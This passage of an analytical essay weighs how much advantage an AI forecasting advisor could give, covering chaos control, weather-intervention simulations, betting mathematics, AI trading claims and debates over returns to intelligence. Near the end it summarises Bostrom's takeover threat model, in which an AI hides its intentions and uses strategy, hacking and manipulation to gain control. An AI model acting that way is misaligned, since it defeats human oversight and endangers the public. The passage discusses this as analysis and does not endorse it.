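| Steps between corrections | Largest possible deviation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 mm |
| 5 | 63 mm |
| 10 | about 2 metres |
| 20 | about 2 kilometres |

Corrections must also be strong enough. If the user can move the part by at most 5 mm per step, a deviation of more than 10 mm will keep growing unless a disturbance helps. Control theorists have also proved that keeping a system stable when its errors double at each step takes at least one bit of information about the system per step, however clever the controller is. If many independent errors are growing at once, the requirements add up.

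For more complicated systems, engineers use model predictive control. The controller plans a short way ahead, carries out only the first action, then measures again and makes a new plan. A firm that sets a yearly budget but revises it every month does something similar.

### Options that do well in many futures

Some decisions allow few corrections, so the first choice has to suit a range of outcomes. Suppose a city must build a sea wall without knowing whether the sea will rise a little or a lot. It can build a low wall, a high wall, or a low wall on foundations wide enough to support a higher one later. The invented costs below, in millions, include flood damage and any later building work.

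| Option | Sea rises a little | Sea rises a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 100 | 600 |
| High wall | 300 | 300 |
| Low wall on wide foundations | 130 | 330 |

The wall on wide foundations is not the cheapest in either case, but it costs at most 30 more than the cheapest option. The low wall can cost 300 more than the cheapest, and the high wall 200 more. Planners call this difference "regret", and one rule for robust planning is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret.

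The wide foundations also reduce the need for an accurate forecast. If p is the probability of a large rise, the expected costs are 100 + 500p for the low wall, 300 for the high wall and 130 + 200p for the wide foundations. The wide foundations have the lowest expected cost whenever p is between 10% and 85%. Two experts who put the chance at 20% and 80% can therefore agree on what to build.

This helps the user but doesn't necessarily give them an advantage over rivals. A rival city with no advisor can also build on wide foundations, and over most of that range a better forecast would not change either city's choice. The advisor is more useful if it invents an option that the rival's engineers missed.

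### Steering chaos with small pushes

So far sensitivity to small errors has only been a problem, but it also means that small actions can have large effects. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke of the University of Maryland showed how to use this. A chaotic system repeatedly comes close to regular patterns of motion but never settles into them. Their method has three steps:

1. Watch the system to find a desirable pattern, and learn how deviations from it grow and how a small change in some setting affects them.
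2. Wait until the system comes close to the pattern by itself.
3. From then on, adjust the setting slightly each time to cancel the latest deviation.

A standard textbook model of an insect population shows why the adjustments can be so small. If x is this generation's population as a share of the largest possible, the next generation's is rx(1 − x), where r measures how fast the insects breed. When r is 4 the population is chaotic. A population of exactly 0.75 would stay there forever, but a small deviation d turns into about −2d in the next generation. Changing r by Δr adds about (3/16)Δr to the next population, so the deviation disappears if

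Δr = (32/3)d

At a population of 0.751, a manager would raise r from 4 to about 4.011, a change of less than 0.3%. If r stayed at 4, the next populations would be 0.748, 0.754 and 0.742, and the swings would keep growing.

A manager who makes only small adjustments has to wait for the right moment. If r can change by at most 1%, the method works only when the population is within about 0.004 of 0.75, and the population may take a few hundred generations to come that close. The manager must also keep adjusting r, because any remaining deviation will start doubling again when the adjustments stop.

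NASA engineers had already used this kind of sensitivity in the 1980s to send ISEE-3, a spacecraft with little fuel left, to a comet. They steered it with small burns and the combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun.

### Weather control in simulations

Attempts to control real storms began before this theory existed. On 16 September 1961, an aircraft dropped eight canisters of silver iodide into the wall of cloud around the eye of Hurricane Esther, and a second aircraft then measured a fall in the wind's energy there. But *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) reports that Project Stormfury, which ran from 1962 to 1981, did not confirm a robust effect. A Japanese research programme now aims to find ways of reducing heavy rainfall by 2050.

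Many computer studies have tested interventions by simulating a storm twice, once with the intervention and once without. Sawada and colleagues object that these studies treat the run without the intervention as what would really have happened, even beyond the time when anyone could have predicted it. *Control Simulation Experiment with the Lorenz's Butterfly Attractor* (Miyoshi and Sun, 2021) introduced a fairer test. One simulation stands in for nature, and the controller receives only imperfect observations of it. The controller makes its own forecasts from those observations and then adds its pushes to the simulated nature.

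Miyoshi and Sun began with Lorenz's three-equation model of convection, whose state circles one of two centres and switches between them erratically, tracing a shape like a butterfly's wings on a graph. Their controller pushed the state slightly whenever any of three forecast models predicted a switch. According to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022), this kept the system on one wing at least 80% of the time.

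Later studies used slightly more realistic models. In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) found that small pushes could prevent extreme events even when the controller observed only part of the system. In *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (2024), the controller looked one day ahead, acted only when most of its forecasts showed an extreme event, and could push at only some of the model's 40 points. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) added changing seasons and random noise, and its controller chose a new push at every time step. Nagai, Bai and colleagues (2025), who adapted model predictive control to Lorenz's three equations for comparison, still considered it uncertain how well the small-push method works compared with others.

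Sawada and colleagues moved from these toy models to a detailed simulation of a tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, their controller used 100 one-hour forecasts to decide where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air. They set it to weaken the storm by raising the central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. They tried six settings that confined the interventions to smaller and smaller areas, and the storm weakened in all but the most restrictive. Drying the air about 250 km from the centre reduced the moisture reaching the tall clouds around the eye, and the strongest winds fell substantially.

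Each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier study of cooling the ocean. But the interventions were strong, equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25–50%, which chemical films on the water have achieved only under idealised conditions. Crews would also have to move the operation every hour. The simulated storm never met land, and the same model produced both the storm and the controller's forecasts. The controller also had hourly measurements of wind, temperature and humidity every 10 km, far more than are available for any real storm. The researchers did not claim to have shown that cyclones are controllable, and left the method's overall success rate to later work.

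Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, argues that making the whole atmosphere follow a chosen course is infeasible, because it would take large changes almost everywhere. Controlling one region is more realistic, but uncontrolled weather keeps flowing in from outside. He estimates how long a controller could hold the region near its chosen course:

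T ≈ (1/λ) ln[(γ + λ)E_in / (b E_out)]

E_in and E_out are the initial differences between the real and desired weather inside and outside the region. Differences outside grow at rate λ and affect the inside with strength b, while the controller reduces differences inside at rate γ. The control time, like the horizon, therefore grows only logarithmically. If differences outside double every day, doubling γ adds at most a day.

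To test this, Sawada simulated a simpler chaotic system from 100 starting states. With enough strong controls across the whole area, the system followed the chosen course. When the same controls were confined to 1/256 of the area, that part stayed on course only briefly. Results varied widely between starting states, and were better when the desired course differed from the natural one mainly inside the controlled part. Moving one isolated storm away from a city is therefore a more promising goal than replacing a cold week with a warm one. The formula gives a limit on how long a controller can hold the weather to one fixed course, but a controller who chose a new target as conditions changed might keep intervening usefully for longer.

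An advisor could help by finding better places and times to push, but it would need a model that represents small disturbances correctly. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses AI weather models to design changes in rainfall, because physics-based models take too much computing for rapid experiments. But in the AI models that Selz and Craig tested, tiny differences grew far too slowly or for the wrong reasons. An advisor that relied on such a model could badly misjudge what a small push would do.

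### When people carry out the corrections

Feedback works only if the user can observe and act before errors become too large to reverse. An advisor that only answers questions has to wait for someone to report what happened, then for others to read its advice, agree to it and carry it out. If a government takes a week to respond, an error that doubles every month grows by about 18% in the meantime, which is usually manageable. An error that doubles every hour would double 168 times. Advice might therefore help steer a housing market or a slow epidemic, but a person relaying instructions could not steer a pinball that hits a disk every twentieth of a second.

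The user can reduce the delay by asking in advance what to do in each case. This works for a few contingencies, but ten stages with three possible outcomes each produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences. The advisor might instead design an automatic controller, which can be both fast and very simple. For example, a rigid pendulum will balance upside down without sensors or forecasts if a motor shakes its pivot up and down quickly enough. An automatic controller gives the user fast control without consulting the advisor each time, but it also means that people have handed some of their decisions to a machine.

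Corrections can work without a perfect model. In the machine-part example, leaving aside disturbances and measurement errors, the deviation shrinks as long as each correction has between 0.5 and 1.5 times its expected effect. But if the user corrects only every five steps, the deviation grows 32-fold between corrections, and the effect has to be within about 3% of what the user expected. Slow users therefore need much better models than fast ones, and an advisor that understands the system better could partly make up for their delays.

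An opponent makes control harder. Suppose a saboteur can secretly move the part just after each measurement. The displacement doubles by the next measurement, so the user must be able to push at least twice as hard as the saboteur to be sure of keeping control. Greater intelligence can't make up for a lack of strength, though it might find a way to keep the saboteur out. Speed can also favour the less intelligent side. A shop that checks its competitor's prices every hour can undo a brilliant pricing plan that the competitor revises once a month.

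Some decisions can't be corrected. A government can't undo a missile strike, or collect every mosquito from an engineered strain after releasing it. It can sometimes split a large decision into smaller ones, for example by testing the mosquitoes on an island first, though the effects on a continent may differ.

Keeping options open can also defeat the purpose of a decision. A country that promises to defend an ally but keeps an easy way out may fail to deter an attack, and a supplier may refuse to build a factory for a customer who can cancel at any time. The country and the customer have to commit themselves to get what they want, so they need a good forecast first.

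## When small repeated advantages add up to dominance

A casino can make money from roulette without being able to predict where the wheel will stop. On a wheel with a single zero, the house wins about 51.4% of even-money bets, so over millions of spins it almost always makes a profit. An advisor might likewise help its user win slightly more than half of many short contests, such as trades or price changes, without seeing far ahead in any of them. How much the user gains depends on how many contests there are, how much the user can stake on each, and how the losers respond.

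### Gambler's ruin

Suppose two rivals stake one unit per round until one of them has everything, and the advisor's user wins each round with probability p = 0.52. Let q = 1 − p, and let P(k) be the user's chance of taking everything from a position of k units out of a total of N. After one more round the user has either k + 1 or k − 1 units, so

P(k) = p P(k + 1) + q P(k − 1)

Since p + q = 1, this rearranges to

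P(k + 1) − P(k) = (q/p) [P(k) − P(k − 1)]

Each extra unit therefore adds q/p times as much to the user's chance as the unit before it. A user with nothing has lost, so P(0) = 0, and a user with everything has won, so P(N) = 1. Adding up the steps gives the gambler's ruin formula:

P(k) = [1 − (q/p)^k] / [1 − (q/p)^N]

If each side starts with n units, this simplifies to 1/(1 + (q/p)^n), where q/p is about 0.923.

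| Units each side starts with | User's chance of taking everything | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1 |
| 5 | 60% | 25 |
| 20 | 83% | about 330 |
| 100 | 99.97% | about 2,500 |

The size of the stakes matters as much as the size of the fortunes. Two rivals with 100 units each who stake 20 at a time are in the same position as two with 5 units each who stake one. Raising the stake from one unit to 20 therefore cuts the user's chance of winning the contest from 99.97% to 60%. The user should prefer many small rounds, and a rival who expects to lose them should prefer a few large ones.

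Greater wealth protects the rival less than one might expect. If the user starts with 20 units and the rival with 100, the user has an 80% chance of taking all 120, compared with about 17% in a fair game.

### How fast an advantage compounds

Most investors don't stake a fixed amount each time. They stake more as they get richer, so their gains compound. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what fraction of their wealth they should stake for the fastest long-run growth. If a bettor stakes a fraction f at even money, the logarithm of their wealth grows on average by

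g = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f)

per bet. This is largest when f = p − q, which is 4% for a bettor who wins 52% of the time. Typical wealth then grows by about 0.08% per bet, which multiplies it by 2.2 over 1,000 bets and by about 3,000 over 10,000. Luck still matters for a long time. The bettor has about a 27% chance of being behind after 1,000 bets, and about a 2% chance after 10,000.

A larger advantage compounds far faster. By the lowest of the estimates discussed earlier, the best possible forecaster could assign a probability of 64% or 36% to events that a market prices at 50%. The forecaster's typical wealth would then double about every 17 bets, compared with about every 870 for someone who wins 52% of bets.

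Staking too much can turn a real advantage into a loss. A user who believed the chance of winning was 55% would stake 10% of their wealth each time. If the chance was really 52%, their typical wealth would shrink by 0.1% per bet, and they would lose nearly two thirds of it over 1,000 bets despite winning more than half of them. The advisor therefore has to know how small its advantage is.

### Skill and the number of bets

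In 1989 the investment researcher Richard Grinold published a rule that relates an investor's results to skill and the number of bets:

IR ≈ IC × √BR

An investor's information ratio (IR) is their average yearly return above a benchmark, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. It roughly equals the information coefficient (IC), which is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, multiplied by the square root of the breadth (BR), which is the number of independent bets per year. Someone who wins 52% of even-money bets has an IC of 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. With 100 bets a year, their IR is 0.4 and they lose money in about one year in three. With 2,500 bets, their IR is 2 and they lose money in only about one year in 44. To do as well with 100 bets a year, they would have to win 60% of them.

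Correlation between bets can destroy most of this benefit. If every pair of the 2,500 bets has a correlation of just 0.01, they are equivalent to only 96 independent bets, and the ratio falls from 2 to 0.4. Adding more bets with the same correlation could never make the total equivalent to more than 100 independent ones.

For a small advantage to grow into dominance, five conditions therefore have to hold:

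1. There are many rounds.
2. Their results are nearly independent.
3. The user can raise the stakes as their wealth grows.
4. The user can survive losing runs.
5. The rivals neither learn nor quit.

### The best record in finance

Financial markets let investors bet repeatedly and spread their money across thousands of positions. The Medallion fund, run by the mathematician Jim Simons's firm Renaissance Technologies, has probably benefited from this more than anyone else. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman reports in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) that the fund earned an average of about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with total trading profits of over $100 billion. Robert Mercer, who helped lead the firm, reportedly told a friend that it was right on about 50.75% of its trades.

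At 66% a year, $1 million would grow to about $4 trillion in 30 years. Medallion made far less because it could not keep increasing its stakes. Large orders push prices against the buyer, so Renaissance held the fund to around $10 billion for years, paid out the profits and closed it to outsiders. A fund held at $10 billion that earns 66% a year makes $6.6 billion every year, so its profits no longer grow exponentially. Renaissance had much less success with larger funds for outside investors. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76%, while the best-known of those funds lost about a fifth of its value.

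### What happens when rivals learn the method

Renaissance is known for its secrecy, and research on published methods suggests why. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2017) examined 97 company characteristics that academic studies had found to predict share returns. For each characteristic, they built a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the lowest. They compared the portfolios' returns over three periods: the years the original study covered, the gap before publication (nearly five years on average), and the years after publication.

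The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month in the original period. Its return was 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Flukes in the original data could explain at most the 26% fall, since some traders probably learned of the findings early. McLean and Pontiff therefore attribute at least 32 percentage points of the 58% fall to investors who read the research and traded on it. Ignoring trading costs, money would double in about ten years at the original rate and in more than twenty at the rate after publication.

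The profits didn't vanish, and they shrank less among shares that were risky or hard to trade, where exploiting a pattern costs more. Trading in the affected shares also increased after publication, as we'd expect if investors had learned the method. Someone using an advisor wouldn't publish the advice, so a private advantage should last longer than these published ones did. But competitors can sometimes infer a method from trades or find it independently.

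The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in 1980 why some profit has to remain. If prices already reflected everything anyone could learn, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so people would stop doing it and prices would no longer reflect what it finds. In equilibrium, prices stay wrong by enough that traders can cover the cost of finding the errors.

Cheap AI research should therefore shrink the profit that remains. FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* puts the cost of analysing every firm in the S&P 500 once at $10,000 or more, and estimates that human analysts would need at least 1,000 hours. If many investors can afford such an analysis, competition should drive the profit from it down towards this lower cost. An advisor that found errors nobody else could find would still earn more than its costs.

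### AI trading claims and the problem of selected winners

Theo Summer, the developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi, achieved the sixth-best return in the site's history, according to the Hindustan Times. Agarwal (2026), in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, dates the feat to before Summer's company, Preseen, existed. (Agarwal has invested in Preseen, so he has an interest in its reputation.)

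Summer's money grew about 55,000-fold. Someone making even-money bets with Kelly's stakes would typically need about 13,600 bets to match that if they won 52% of the time, and about 275 if they won 64%. Luck alone could also produce that much growth. Sixteen double-or-nothing wins in a row turn $35 into $2.3 million, with a chance of 1 in 65,536. If a million people with no skill tried it, about 15 would succeed, and only those 15 would be interviewed. Prediction markets have millions of users, so we should expect a few spectacular records even if nobody has any skill.

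Independently scored contests provide better evidence. Agarwal reports that Preseen's bot came first out of 164 in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025 and third out of 1,283 in the spring 2026 cup, then missed the top five in the summer cup. This record suggests that the bot is skilled, but that several competitors are similarly skilled.

One founder of FutureSearch told Astral Codex Ten that his company was beating the stock market by 25%. On its own page, the company reports 21% a year for a portfolio that existed only on paper, from August 2025 to May 2026. It also reports a Sharpe ratio of 3.1, a measure similar to Grinold's ratio that uses a safe investment as the benchmark. An unskilled portfolio would have less than a 1 in 250 chance of doing that well over about nine months. But if several hundred unskilled groups had run such portfolios, one or two would have matched it by luck,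 and those are the ones most likely to announce their results. Paper trades also don't move market prices.

A forecaster with an advantage can quickly run out of bets available at good prices. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* (2026) describes a simulated attempt to invest $100,000 on 26 February, using only real offers on the Kalshi exchange. The AI system had forecast 153 markets and disagreed with the price enough to bet on 24. The simulation could invest only about $50,000 at acceptable prices. The largest disagreement was over whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 rockets that month. The market price implied a 6% chance and the AI forecast 45%, but the simulation could bet only $60 on that market.

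The 24 positions weren't independent either, because four of them, holding almost a third of the money, concerned the same Senate race in Texas. At least three of those four would lose if James Talarico won the Democratic primary. The Hindustan Times later reported that FutureSearch's Kalshi portfolio had gained 6% since June on an initial $100,000.

Examining every account is a better way to look for skill than examining the famous ones. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) did this with 9.3 million trades on Polymarket, another prediction market. It split profits into those from betting on whether something would happen and those from betting on when. Of 13,241 accounts with enough trades on timing, 7.8% had statistically significant timing profits at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about 5%. The study estimates that between 1.4% and 3.8% had real skill at timing, and that almost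 none had skill at predicting whether events would happen.

The timing skill lasted. Of the accounts that did significantly well in the earlier half of their markets, 22.5% also did significantly well in the later half, compared with 9% of the other accounts. The skilled accounts were also larger than most. A small group seems to have a repeatable advantage, though we can't tell from the test how many of them used AI.

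Such opportunities may be most common where there is little money to win. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculated what a trader would have earned on Kalshi by following various statistical election models. No model made a profit on the presidential contests, where people had traded more than $200 million. The one model that clearly beat Kalshi did so on individual House districts, which attracted less than 0.1% of the money traded on the site's election contracts. Even on the national presidential contest, though, someone who trusted Polymarket's prices and bet against Kalshi's would have gained 73 cents per dollar. This was only one election, so it is weak evidence that the method would work again.

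Preseen's other founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon. He told The Straits Times, in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy his company's forecasts. If he is right on both points, ordinary bettors may leave, and the remaining traders will mostly try to outguess systems like their own.

### Branwen's argument

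In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that small advantages can have enormous consequences. He is answering people who expect AI to have modest effects because many important problems get drastically harder as they get larger. Their argument assumes that an AI that can solve slightly larger problems would get only slightly larger rewards, and that these would make little difference in the long run.

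Branwen rejects both assumptions. A runner can win a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company that removed the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its routes would have a major advantage, because its profit is only a few per cent of its revenue. Advantages also accumulate over a series of contests. Branwen calculates that the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

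The chess example is less helpful for small advantages, because winning 94% of games is a large one. A short match adds little to a small advantage. A player who wins 52% of games wins only 54% of five-game matches, and would need a match of about 5,200 games to have a 99.8% chance of winning.

Branwen also points out that many achievements depend on several things all going right, so small improvements in each multiply. Suppose a plan needs ten independent steps to succeed, and each has an 80% chance. The plan then has an 11% chance of success. An advisor that raised each step's chance to 85% would raise the plan's to 20%. A user could gain this even in a single attempt at developing a vaccine or winning an election, if the advice improved every step and opponents didn't respond by making the steps harder.

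### Rivals who copy, combine or change the game

The main reply to Branwen is that rivals will respond while a small advantage accumulates. The simplest response is to copy it. Suppose the user and the rival start with 100 units each, and the rival catches up after 500 rounds, when the user has gained 20 units on average. The game is fair from then on, so the user's chance of eventually taking everything is 120/200, or 60%, instead of 99.97%.

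Copying AI forecasters seems fairly easy so far. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that giving a language model a good set of tools and instructions improves its forecasts by about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. A rival without these additions could reach the same accuracy about nine months later by using a newer model. In a survey of people who had built forecasting bots, the time they reported spending had almost no correlation with their scores (0.08). *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues more generally that the most expensive AI models will eventually be little more capable than models built with modest resources. This doesn't prove that rivals could quickly copy a superhuman advisor, whose owner might guard it closely.

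Rivals can also form a coalition. Pooling their money does little by itself, since a user with 20 units has an 80% chance of beating a coalition with 100. But if pooling their knowledge cut the user's chance of winning each round from 52% to 48%, the user's chance of taking everything would fall from 80% to about 0.03%. Long contests magnify small advantages for whichever side has them, so a forecast of dominance can depend on a few percentage points that nobody can measure in advance.

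A rival who can't match the user may be able to change the game. With 20 units each, a rival who stakes everything on one round has a 48% chance of winning, compared with 17% if the stakes stay small. Rivals can also stop playing, as a casino does when it bans a successful card counter, and keep whatever they haven't yet lost. In a zero-sum game, a rival who learns the minimax strategy keeps the user's expected gain per round from exceeding the game's value.

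Branwen could answer that all these responses take time, and that rivals first have to notice what is happening. An advisor could recommend ways to delay the responses, such as having the user win less often than possible or offering some members of a coalition a better deal. Medallion's long record shows that secrecy can protect an advantage for decades, but delaying rivals gets harder the more a user wins.

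### Politics and war

Decisive political and military events are rare. At one contest a year, the gambler's ruin game in which each side starts with 20 units would last about 330 years on average. Even a user with a 64% chance of winning each decisive event would have only a 75% chance of winning at least three of five. A government defending its capital city also can't choose to risk only 4% of it, and a state that loses an early war may not survive long enough to benefit from being right more often.

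The outcomes are also correlated. A recession can turn voters against governing parties in a dozen countries at once, and a flaw in one type of missile can affect every battle in which an army uses it. An advisor could add to the correlation, because one mistaken view of an opponent might distort its advice on sanctions, alliances and troop movements. Advice on fifty decisions may then amount to only a few independent bets.

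Political and military successes are usually public, so rivals can see that they need to respond. A trader, by contrast, can take small profits from thousands of strangers who never learn who beat them. If a country wins three border disputes in a row, its neighbours will buy weapons and sign treaties with one another. Rivals may also have advisors of their own. Veselovsky told The Straits Times that he worries Russia or China might have better forecasting systems.

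Small advantages should matter more within a campaign or a war, where there can be thousands of quick, similar decisions. A political party can test many versions of a message. An air-defence commander who stops 84% of incoming drones instead of 80% lets through a fifth fewer. These gains are valuable, but both sides can also bring in new units. A user who wins 52% of 100 rounds gains four units on average, so a rival whose factories or allies supply five units in that time more than replaces its losses.

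Advice on production could therefore matter more than advice on individual battles. An economy can compound like a successful bettor's wealth, but without winning anything from an opponent. A country that grew by 3% a year while its rival grew by 2% would double in size relative to the rival in about 70 years, if the rival never adopted the same methods.

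## How far ahead an advisor's advantage could reach

Small repeated advantages matter most when decisions are frequent. But a company rarely chooses where to build a factory, and it lives with the result for decades. For decisions like this, an advisor's value depends on how much further ahead it can predict than a rival can.

### Skill at middle distances

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), argue that intelligence helps most with events that are neither very near nor very far away. Their reasoning has four steps:

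1. Very near events are easy to predict, so a sophisticated forecaster has little advantage over a simple one.
2. Somewhat further ahead there is more uncertainty, but more data and better reasoning can reduce it.
3. Systems in which many people interact become unpredictable at some finite distance. Beyond it, even the best forecaster can do no better than a rule of thumb.
4. Engineers, doctors and lawyers mostly work at middle distances, while chief executives and politicians mostly work beyond them. AI should therefore have a large advantage in engineering and a small one in strategy.

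They call the graph that illustrates this a cartoon, and the only measurements they give of how accuracy falls as predictions reach further ahead are for weather forecasts.

Barak and Edelman then imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisors, and AI runs the other entirely. An advisor in the first firm has to explain its recommendations in terms people can check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The AI chief executive could also follow plans that nobody can explain, like a chess program that gives up its queen because it has calculated an answer to every reply. The second firm would benefit only if its board obeyed the AI for years without understanding why. They see almost no evidence that such plans work outside games.

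They also expect AI systems to have trouble learning long-range strategy by trial and error. If each step of a plan has a 20% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 1% of 20-step plans get far enough for the system to learn anything from them. A company also can't return to an earlier position and try again, as a chess program can.

In this comparison, the advisor's user is the human chief executive. If Barak and Edelman are right, the user loses little by making the decisions instead of handing them to the AI. Under their argument, the user could still have a large edge over a rival with no AI, and they expect AI to be extremely useful for decisions made within a chosen strategy. One commenter on the LessWrong copy, *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, wondered how long the distinction between advising and deciding would last, since a human who always follows an AI's advice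 is close to being its "peripheral".

### What executives' test scores can tell us

Barak and Edelman support their argument with test results from the Swedish army, which examined nearly all young men when military service was compulsory. Scores run from 1 to 9 with an average of 5. The figures come from Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above the average man |
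|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of intelligence scores, about three standard deviations above average. The heads of the largest companies earned three times as much as doctors, so the two think companies would already have hired cleverer leaders if that helped.

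A commenter on the essay by Barak and Edelman gave four reasons to doubt this. Good chief executives are quite clever, even if they aren't among the very cleverest people. There are many kinds of mental ability, and the tests measure only some of them. Experience matters a lot. And companies don't always choose the people who would perform best.

*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2015) supports the last point. It used the same army tests to study 1.3 million Swedish men, of whom 26,000 ran companies. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, but in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, height and "non-cognitive" traits such as emotional stability. Managers who had a better combination than that median head, but never ran a large company during the seven years of the study, outnumbered the heads of large companies by more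 than a hundred to one. The three traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay. Companies evidently choose their leaders for other reasons too, or partly by chance.

The Swedish scores include nobody outside the human range, so they can't show how much an AI would gain from intelligence far beyond it. If companies appoint the most suitable man in every thousand, and suitability has a correlation of r with the test score, the average score of those appointed is about 3.4r standard deviations above the mean. The figure of 0.85 for large companies implies that r is about 0.25, so intelligence matters but other qualities matter more. Each extra standard deviation of intelligence raises suitability by a quarter of a standard deviation. If this relationship held far beyond the human range, an AI 12 standard deviations above average would gain three standard deviations of suitability, enough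 to turn an average candidate into roughly the best in a thousand. Nobody knows whether it would hold that far.

### Objections about long plans

An AI needs only one long plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such plan fails, as a reader of the original essay pointed out. But the AI also has to recognise the plan that works. Suppose one long plan in a thousand would succeed, and the AI judges each plan correctly 99% of the time. It will approve about ten bad plans for every good one, so an approved plan has only about a 9% chance of working. Considering more plans doesn't raise that chance unless the AI also judges them better, which is hardest for plans that depend on distant events.

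Another reader objected that scientists and engineers also need long-term plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Many executives think mostly about the next quarter, and many politicians about the next election. This objection weakens the use of occupations as a measure of how far ahead people plan. It weakens the argument about chaos less, because a mathematical problem stays the same while people work on it. Intelligence may help most with long plans when nothing outside the plan changes.

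The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy disputed the appeal to chaos in a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of *AI will change the world but won't take it over*. She wrote that chaos erases all information about the starting state only in systems confined to a limited range of states. Economies and technologies have kept growing, and she thinks this leaves ample room for superior long-term planning. Barak replied that a forecaster can separate such a system into a predictable trend, which a simple rule captures best, and a chaotic part, which is noise in the long run.

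Barak's reply works better for someone who only watches the trend than for someone who can change it. A simple rule may predict a country's growth as well as any complicated model, but the government can't use it to decide which research to fund. Kosoy also noted that slow and fast processes run at the same time, so a planner can start with the slow ones and work back to decide what to do this year.

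### Amodei and Bostrom on returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between these two. He proposes asking how much extra intelligence helps with each task, as an economist might ask how much extra labour helps. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the outside world, missing data, inherent complexity, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics. On complexity, he writes that even an incredibly powerful AI could generally predict a chaotic system "only marginally further ahead" than people and computers do today.

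Amodei nevertheless expects AI to have very large effects, because most of these limits loosen with time. An AI that lacks data, for example, can design an instrument to collect them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thought he still underestimated AI by assuming that it would stay only slightly cleverer than the cleverest humans for five to ten years. This criticism applies more to invention than to prediction, because errors in predicting a chaotic system would grow just as fast for a far cleverer AI.

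Nick Bostrom expects much more from superhuman strategy. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 8* lists six "superpowers" he thinks an AI might use to take control of the world. One is strategizing, or achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition. The others are improving its own intelligence, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. In *Superintelligence*, he imagines an AI that uses strategizing to develop "a robust plan" for its long-term goals. The AI may hide its intentions until it no longer needs to.

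Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest against plans that depend on a long chain of predicted moves and countermoves. A robust plan can do without such a chain, so the word "robust" removes part of the disagreement. Other commenters added that an AI with no advantage in complicated long-term plans would choose short ones, such as breaking into computers. But a robust plan still has to survive opposition, and Bostrom's scenario assumes that nobody of comparable ability is trying to stop it.

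Chess offers some evidence of how much superior planning can achieve. The EA Forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* observes that DeepMind's AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and that experts can understand most of its moves. The post also estimates that AlphaZero would lose reliably to a grandmaster if it started without its queen. This estimate is calculated from chess ratings rather than taken from a match, and it assumes that each pawn's worth of lost material lowers a player's effective rating by the same number of points. A reply suggested that the conclusions would differ for games with more strategic choice, such as Go. War and politics offer more choice than either game, but the opposing sides rarely start with equal forces.

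### A simple estimate

None of these writers estimates how many months or years an advisor might add. If errors double at a steady rate, the horizon formula gives a rough answer:

G = D × log₂ k

G is the extra horizon, D is the time errors take to double, and k is how many times smaller the advisor makes the initial error. The logarithm is the number of times the advisor halves that error. If errors double every three months and the advisor makes the initial error eight times smaller, it has halved the error three times and gains nine months. To gain five years, it would need to halve the error 20 times, making it about a million times smaller.

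The extra horizon gives the user a head start. Suppose rivals can foresee a shortage of some metal a year in advance, and the user can foresee it 21 months in advance. The user has nine months to buy the metal before rivals see the shortage coming. But if they notice the purchases after four months and work out the reason, the head start ends then. If R is the time rivals need to notice and respond, the useful period is

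U = the smaller of G and R

The same assumptions show where the advisor's advantage is greatest. In the next table, errors double every three months, and an error of 100% means the forecast is useless. The rival's error starts at about 6%, and the advisor's starts at an eighth of that.

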